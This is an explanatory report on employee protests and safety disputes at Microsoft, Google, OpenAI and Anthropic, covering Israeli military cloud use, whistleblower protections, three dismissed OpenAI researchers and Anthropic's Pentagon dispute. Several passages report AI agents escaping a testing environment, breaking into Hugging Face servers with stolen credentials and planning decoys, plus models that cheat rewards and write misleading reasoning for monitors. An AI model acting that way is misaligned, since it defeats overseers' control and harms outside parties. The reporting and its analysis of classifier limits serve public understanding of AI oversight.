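The first review mainly addressed whether the technology had helped to target or harm people. That question doesn't cover an archive of phone calls well, because storing a call injures nobody directly, though an analyst may later use it to choose a target. The second review started from surveillance, which Microsoft's terms of service forbid even when nobody is physically harmed. But the difference in scope doesn't entirely excuse the first review, because Microsoft had also announced that it found no breach of those terms.

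Access to the customer's data does not explain the difference. Smith wrote that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's content, because it protects its customers' privacy. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They could see that a customer was storing a very large amount of data in the Netherlands and could read what employees had written about it, but they couldn't listen to the recordings.

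The biggest difference between the spring and August reviews was the evidence each began with. In the spring, the reviewers had general reports that a large customer was using Azure and AI in a war. In August, investigators had the name of a unit, a type of file, two countries and a starting date, and could check each against the company's records. They also knew which account to look at, so the 11,500 terabytes of data were hard to miss.

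Smith thanked the Guardian for this, explaining that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not access "in light of our customer privacy commitments". That reasonably describes what the Israeli officers contributed. But reporters also had leaked Microsoft documents and talked to Microsoft employees, so some of the evidence was already inside the company during the first review, which cleared it.

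Microsoft has not explained why its reviewers missed this evidence. They may not have interviewed the employees who knew about it, or those employees may have kept quiet. One change Microsoft announced in June 2026 concerns how employees should "navigate" security clearances outside the United States in their work for the company. This suggests that some staff in Israel may have felt bound to keep the customer's secrets from their employer, though Microsoft hasn't said so. If so, interviewing dozens more employees might not have uncovered the evidence.

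### What the protesters achieved and what the reporters achieved

Microsoft opened the second review on 15 August because of the Guardian's report, by its own account, and the evidence in that report led to the cut-off. The encampment and the occupation of Smith's office came after the review opened, so those protests cannot have caused it.

The staff still mattered in two ways. Their complaints, along with earlier press reports, prompted the first review, after which Microsoft said publicly that the military had complied with its terms. This made the Guardian's later findings more embarrassing. Some of the Guardian's sources were also Microsoft employees, and they had more effect than their colleagues who interrupted speeches. Smith announced the decision in a message to employees, writing that "many of you care about this topic". The protests may have made Microsoft act faster or explain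 itself more fully, but no public evidence shows how much.

Google had noisier protests and more dismissals than Microsoft, and plenty of damaging press coverage, yet Nimbus continued. Two differences seem important. The leaks about Google showed that it had knowingly accepted a risk, while the leaks about Microsoft described a particular use that broke a published rule. Microsoft had also kept the right to enforce that rule, because it served the ministry under its ordinary terms, in what it called "a standard commercial relationship", and could disable a subscription. The Nimbus tender forbids the suppliers to withhold service, so Google's staff would have had to persuade it to break a contract.

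### What continued after the cut-off

Microsoft stopped providing services for one use by one Israeli military unit. Its final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, still lists software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI, including translation, among what the company provides to the defence ministry. Microsoft also continues to help protect Israel's networks against attack. The summary adds little to Covington's factual findings, which Microsoft says had not changed since September.

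The surveillance may have moved to Amazon's cloud. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to transfer the data there, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* summarises a November 2026 Guardian report based on leaked documents and military sources. According to that report, the Israeli military had already put 3.5 million photographs on Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians with facial recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had written to Google and Amazon about their human rights promises. It got no substantive answer from Google and no acknowledgement from Amazon.

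The main change for staff inside Microsoft is a reporting channel called "Trusted Technology Review", which Smith announced in autumn 2025. Any employee who thinks that the development or deployment of a product breaks company policy can report it there, anonymously if they choose. An internal team follows up and passes the report on where it sees fit. The channel could well bring misuse to light sooner, because an engineer who learned that a customer was storing intercepted calls would now have an obvious place to report it. But Microsoft hasn't promised to publish the reports or tell employees how it acted on them, and the channel doesn't give employees access to contracts, so those who report a problem will have to trust the company to have dealt with it.

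Microsoft also said it would tighten its checks before signing national security contracts, review how its policies apply when circumstances change, and give staff more guidance. These measures could reduce the risk more than the reporting channel does, since they can stop a sale before the customer depends on the service. So far Microsoft has described them only in general terms, and much of the work is still under way. In December 2025 its shareholders rejected a proposal for an assessment of how well its human rights checks work, according to The National (2026).

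In May 2026, news outlets reported that Microsoft had fired the general manager of its Israeli business. EFF complained that the public should not have to "infer the connection" between the firing and the investigation. EFF, Amnesty International and other groups had just asked Microsoft to release its full findings.

The objections continued in June, when a worker at a Microsoft data centre in northern Italy resigned and emailed thousands of colleagues to accuse the company of complicity, as Domani's *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft* reports. Some staff who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 also cited Israel. A year after the Redmond encampment, its organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

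On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app that Palestinians must use to request permits to work, seek medical care, pray or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli 'apartheid' via military permit app* reports that the complaint draws on records from a Microsoft whistleblower, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed independently. The groups say the records show that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication. If they are right, Microsoft was still running part of Israel's system for controlling Palestinians' movements more than a year after it cut off the phone archive, and the public again learned of it from a leak.

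## Safety objections inside OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

The protesters at Google, Amazon and Microsoft objected to particular customers, but many of the objectors at OpenAI and Anthropic worry that their employer is building and releasing powerful models too fast, regardless of who buys them. A company can't resolve that concern by letting one contract lapse, because building more powerful models is its main business.

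### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and test models. Because the chips that provide it are expensive and scarce, the promise looked like a more serious commitment than publishing a principle.

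*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received close to that share. The company's quarterly budgets gave it far less, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas. In 2026 Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

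The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in 2024 without breaking the promise. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members.

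Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about "core priorities" for quite some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point". He complained that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks.

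Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman, though another said it went back to the team's beginnings. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win it more chips. The revolt was the most effective use OpenAI's employees have made of their collective power, and it also weakened the team in charge of the company's most ambitious safety research.

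Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They wanted to focus more on testing models in development and less on theories about controlling future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the advantages of moving the researchers into OpenAI's wider research arm, where they would be less isolated, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model can find its faults earlier. But they lose their own budget, and outsiders can no longer check whether the company has kept a promise to fund them.

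Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) described a pattern across technology companies. Executives favour a team that studies the harm their products might do, then lose interest and cut its funding. Some members speak out, and the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Something similar later happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI reassigned the team's head in July 2024. After another change of leadership, a spokesperson said several teams now shared the work.

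### Equity and silence

In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or acknowledge that they had made this promise. If they broke it, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Employees also heard that they would lose this equity if they refused to sign.

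Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", refused anyway. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says he risked losing nearly $2 million.

After the report, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and would fix the paperwork, and the company soon released former employees from the clause. But the threat of losing equity can silence people even if it is never carried out. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, also wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the correction was incomplete, because the company had still not said whether it might bar its critics from ever selling their equity. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so equity that an employee could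 keep but never sell would have been worth little.

On 4 June 2024 Saunders, Kokotajlo and 11 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so without effective regulation, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies for four commitments:

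1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism through people's equity;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
3. to let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

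The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first. They also noted that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared did not involve breaking the law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* finds that California's statute still has this gap. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names.

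### What OpenAI set up

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike published his reasons for leaving. Altman, the chief executive whose priorities Leike had criticised, was one of its first members. He left the committee that September, when the board made it more independent and gave it the power to delay a release. The committee still existed in October 2026. Its power to delay a release could make it a real safeguard, but it deliberates in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever overruled management.

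OpenAI announced the hotline in March 2024, before the protests, at the end of an outside investigation into Altman's removal. Tech Brew notes that the investigation never produced a written report. Staff could use the hotline to complain anonymously inside the company, but this met only part of the second demand, since the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and independent experts.

In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, in which it tells employees where to take a complaint and promises not to retaliate against them. Publishing the policy was useful because outsiders could compare the company's conduct with its rules. But two years later, three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed were still asking it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess".

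OpenAI's change to its exit agreements probably did more than any of the new bodies, since it removed a penalty for telling the public about a risk. The company made the change because a reporter published the terms and at least one employee had been willing to lose a large sum of money rather than accept them.

### The escapes and the pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a testing ground. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI describing how the agents had set up a message board to coordinate and had planned to "sacrifice" some of the group as decoys. Anthropic also disclosed escapes, and the two companies' disclosures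 came about a week apart. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development if necessary. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, and 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed (Fortune, 2026).

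Executives could sign because the petition didn't require their companies to do anything. The Decoder noted that the text called for the ability to brake, not for a pause, and that the signatories disagreed among themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saw this as a strength, since people could support it without agreeing on how grave the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. Although Amodei's name was on the list, 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous.

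In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI described new reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use.

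The incidents explain these pauses better than the petition does. OpenAI gave the research model's internet access as the reason for the September pause, and the signatories had asked for government action. But staff did influence the company's response through their safety work. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni took part in the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang co-led the programme on safety cases. OpenAI had dismissed all three by the time it described its new reviews.

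### Three dismissals

News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and later said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

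The researchers gave their account on 8 October in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within their job mandates.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models open to monitoring. He says he checked in with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

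Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

Part of the disagreement over METR is whether OpenAI's rules were settled. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say the investigation had no precedent and the company was writing the policies for it "in real time". Both could be sincere. Korbak may have told METR what he thought an investigator needed to know, and OpenAI may have thought it was too much. But a rule is hardly clear if the company is still writing it. OpenAI could help settle the point by publishing the rules that applied to contact with METR at the time, without revealing what Korbak said.

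OpenAI's relations with its auditors were already sensitive. In a 9 September letter, Senator Blumenthal had cited reporting that the company might have limited the independent audit of the break-in. Three days later, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing as a pretext to give evaluators less access. OpenAI has not linked the firings to METR or the break-in.

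Whatever the reason for the firings, they harm the staff who remain. Wang wrote that the message to them was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The Right to Warn signatories had mostly sought protection for people who go outside the company after internal routes fail. A promise limited to such people would not have protected Korbak, who says he lost his job over talks with an auditor the company had hired.

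### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic could point staff who feared it would build too fast to its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

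Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem across the industry. Each company may do better by continuing, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would be better off slowing down together. This is a serious argument against pausing alone. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable because it committed the company before it had so much to lose by stopping. Without it, staff who think a model is too dangerous can no longer point to a rule that requires the company to stop, and have to persuade executives at the moment when stopping would hurt the business most.

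In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February change and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. A defender could answer that Anthropic was honest to withdraw a promise it no longer expected to keep, and that it has still slowed down at times; a spokesperson said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. But Anthropic was free to rewrite its promise whenever it chose, as Google was with its AI principles.

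Some researchers have left Anthropic over such worries. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to act on one's values. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September reached a far larger audience. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him putting the risk above 10 per cent within the next decade.

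Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the letter led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit was a loud use of voice, though he aimed it mainly at politicians and the public. That makes sense if he accepted the companies' argument that none of them could stop alone.

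### Keeping the strongest models inside

By late 2026, the worry had spread well beyond the people who resigned. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

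The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at winning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety guardrails. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models reportedly show less of this reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them.

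Mills's report relies on anonymous sources and gives no number for "many employees", so it can't establish how common this view is. But senior people have voiced similar fears under their own names. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The last remark bears on a proposal, which staff at both companies have been debating, to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. Outsiders might then get products built with such a model but no direct access to it.

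Keeping a model internal would protect the public from some dangers. Criminals couldn't ask it to help them attack a hospital's computers, and millions of people wouldn't be depending on it if it turned out to have a hidden fault. An employee who mainly fears misuse would have good reason to support this.

Withholding a model from release does much less to address an employee's fear that the company will lose control of it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. A company that withholds its best model will also want to use it, especially to write code and do AI research, which gives the model access to the systems that build its successors. The company might even take more risks with the model, since no customer would see the failures.

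Internal use also leaves fewer people able to notice a problem. Customers, academics and journalists can test a released model and publish what they find. With an internal model, the public depends on the company's account, any outside evaluators it lets in, and staff who are willing to talk. OpenAI's new review takes place before a model passes from research to staff use. That is a better point than just before public release, because the review then covers even models the company never sells. But the reviewers would have to understand models that may be hiding their reasoning. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than the people checking them "will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

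## Anthropic, Palantir and the offer of a classifier, 2026

In most of the earlier disputes, staff objected to something their executives wanted to do, but at Anthropic in early 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government then tried to shut the company out of federal and military business, and two courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. During the dispute, Amodei told his staff that Palantir had offered Anthropic a tool for keeping them quiet.

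### The two red lines

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, well before the dispute. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than it gave the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but never for the two excluded purposes.

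That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

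Amodei argued for the limits on weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations. He said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to fight without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he thought AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would permit too much. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, notes that the government has often claimed it may legally buy commercial data about Americans in bulk and analyse it. Such data is much more revealing if a model can read all of it.

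The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and denied wanting to develop autonomous weapons that work "without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have restricted the department very little. It objected to letting a supplier set them. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander under attack can reasonably object to having to make that call.

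But the customer can partly change what counts as "lawful." Amodei pointed out that the requirement for a human to be involved in firing weapons is a Pentagon policy, which Hegseth could change by himself.

### From the ultimatum to the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department and its partners from working with it. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military needs it.

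Hegseth also told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns. Employees of two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Google, tried to take that leverage away. On 26 February, the day Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, they signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes it as urging their executives to resist pressure from the Pentagon. The signatories wanted their companies to refuse the same two uses. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March.

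The strategy made sense because the Pentagon would have nobody to switch to if every leading supplier held the same red lines. But the strategy could work only if the executives held out too, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after the letter appeared.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies.

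Amodei said that late in the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused. According to The Decoder, Amodei called this the one line in the contract that "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about" and found the request very suspicious.

The offer has a less sinister explanation. Intelligence agencies collect foreign communications in bulk, and the Pentagon's lawyers may have feared that the phrase would restrict that too, though they could have asked for narrower wording. If Amodei's account is accurate, the two sides had come to disagree almost solely about the practice that the law may allow and Anthropic wanted to forbid, so it is hard to see the dispute as purely about the principle of who decides.

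Negotiations continued after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days he announced that no negotiation was active.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The results differ so much that anyone who knows only one will misunderstand where the case stands.

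| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the designation** | A military procurement statute dating from a 2010 effort to protect defence systems | A 2018 supply chain security law |
| **Early ruling** | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
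| **Final ruling** | Designation overturned, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before the designation. She relied heavily on the Pentagon's own documents. In a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

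The appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about both the motive and the risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The opinion also mentions a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The judges wrote that balancing such risks was a job for the president and the Secretary of War.

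The two courts interpreted AI's unpredictability differently. At the hearing in May, Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In Lin's court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability alone justified excluding a supplier, the Pentagon would have to exclude every supplier, so its case against Anthropic in particular depends on whether it had good reason to distrust the company.

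Lin's ruling did not reopen military contracts to Anthropic, because the designation under the 2018 law survives. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court probably would. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the government's appeal against Lin's March order as still open in October.

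On the day Anthropic sued, employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asked in their personal capacities to file a brief in California supporting the company. The 38 signatories argued that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness and "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong.

In August, Lin cited the brief to support her finding that the government's measures would discourage others from speaking. The government had not contested that point, so she would probably have ruled the same way without the brief. Still, the signatories had publicly supported a competitor against a government their employers wanted to sell to. They had also put their professional judgement before a judge who had to consider it, which they could not have done by petitioning a chief executive.

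### The memo

Amodei sent his memo to staff on 27 February, within hours of the blacklisting and OpenAI's announcement. The Information, a technology news outlet, published it on 4 March. Amodei spends much of the memo attacking OpenAI, whose agreement allowed "all lawful purposes" but included a "safety layer" of technical protections. He wrote that OpenAI cared more about "placating employees" than about safeguarding the use of its AI, according to TechRadar.

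He made the same charge against Palantir. By his account, Palantir had also offered OpenAI its classifier, the program meant to block certain uses. He thought Palantir was selling companies with unhappy employees something that "placates them or makes what is happening invisible to them".

A tool that placates staff gives them a reason to believe the forbidden use isn't happening, while one that hides the use removes the evidence that would make them ask. Either would calm a company's engineers without requiring the customer to change anything.

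Amodei wrote that such protections in general are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. This is his best-known figure, but he introduced it as Anthropic's "general sense", so it is an impression and not an estimate of the share of forbidden requests a classifier would catch. His technical argument can be tested without it.

### What a classifier can see

A classifier works well when the problem is visible in the text, as in a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Anthropic's red lines are harder for a classifier to check because they depend on facts that may not appear in the text.

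An analyst might give Claude a table of phone locations, with the phones identified only by number, and ask which phones are regularly at the same address overnight. The wording of the question may be the same whether this is ordinary intelligence work on members of a foreign militia or the surveillance Anthropic wanted to forbid, in which a data broker has sold the government the movements of everyone in an American city.

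Suppose users send 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them forbidden, and the forbidden requests look exactly like the permitted ones. If the classifier flags 5 per cent of the permitted requests, it will also flag about 5 per cent of the forbidden ones, because it can't tell them apart. Making the classifier stricter would raise both rates equally, so it wouldn't help.

| Classifier | Forbidden requests stopped | Forbidden requests missed | Permitted requests blocked | Share of flags that are correct |
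|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text, flags 5% | 50 | 950 | 4,950 | 1% |
| Reads the text, flags 95% | 950 | 50 | 94,050 | 1% |
| Also knows the data's source, flags 80% of forbidden and 1% of permitted requests | 800 | 200 | 990 | 45% |

The lenient classifier misses 950 of the 1,000 forbidden requests. The strict one stops 950, but it also blocks 95 per cent of legitimate work, and no military customer would accept that. With either classifier, a flagged request is exactly as likely to be forbidden as one picked at random, so a person who reviewed the flags would learn nothing from them.

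False alarms also have consequences that the calculation leaves out. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, but the government kept citing the episode in court. Refusals of this kind helped persuade the appeals judges that Claude was a risk, so a supplier that wants to keep a military customer has a strong reason to make its classifier lenient.

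The last row of the table shows what would happen if the database attached a trustworthy label to each record, stating where it came from and whether it concerned Americans. The classifier could then distinguish requests whose wording is identical, and nearly half of its flags would be correct, enough for a reviewer to work through. A classifier that sees all the requests together could also count them, and so distinguish a question about one phone, which may be an investigation, from the same question about two million phones, which is mass surveillance. Many real requests would also contain clues, such as American addresses, so even a text-only classifier would usually do somewhat better than chance.

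Autonomous weapons are a harder case. A model might rank vehicles in an image by how likely they are to be missile launchers. An officer may then study the list and decide whether to fire, or software may pass the first entry straight to a weapon. Nobody can tell which from the request alone, but an engineer who inspects the application around the model could.

This complicates Amodei's case against Palantir. Anthropic supplies the model and can't see what users type. Palantir builds the application, so it is much better placed to know which database a request draws on and where the answer goes. A Palantir classifier able to use that information might have been far better than theatre. But Palantir and its customer would also have controlled the information, and Anthropic's staff would have had to trust the companies and officials whose conduct worried them. The classifier would count as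 a safeguard only if someone independent checked the labels and its flags reached a person able to stop the use.

Claude Gov's monitor didn't meet this last condition. It gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

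So Anthropic's red lines also depended on the customer's honesty. But a contract, unlike a classifier, can bind people who know whose data they are analysing and whether an officer will review the result. It also gives a government lawyer who hears of a forbidden project a reason to say no. Because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, it had little protection besides the contract's wording, so a single phrase about bulk data could be worth losing the deal over.

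### How far to trust Amodei

Amodei was attacking a competitor that had just taken his customer. He wrote that his main concern was to make sure OpenAI's version of events didn't persuade its employees, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch". That was unfair, since many of them had signed letters supporting Anthropic's red lines. On 5 March he apologised for the memo's tone and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The second statement retracts more than the tone, although he didn't single out the claims about Palantir or classifiers.

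He could know what Palantir proposed, but he was guessing at its motives. A contractor that hears a supplier worry about surveillance might offer a filter because it thinks the filter would help, and Palantir may well describe the conversation differently. The offer is also weak evidence about OpenAI's protections, since a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans told The Information that the company isn't using Palantir for its Pentagon work.

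Anthropic also did military work, so it could not lecture others as a pacifist company. Claude was already part of Palantir's Maven system during the Iran war, and Anthropic had entered a drone-swarm contest. It told the Pentagon that it had never objected to a particular military operation. After the designation, it offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost for as long as the military needed them. This is consistent with Amodei's stated position, which always allowed most military work, but the memo's praise for Anthropic's integrity therefore applies to only two uses.

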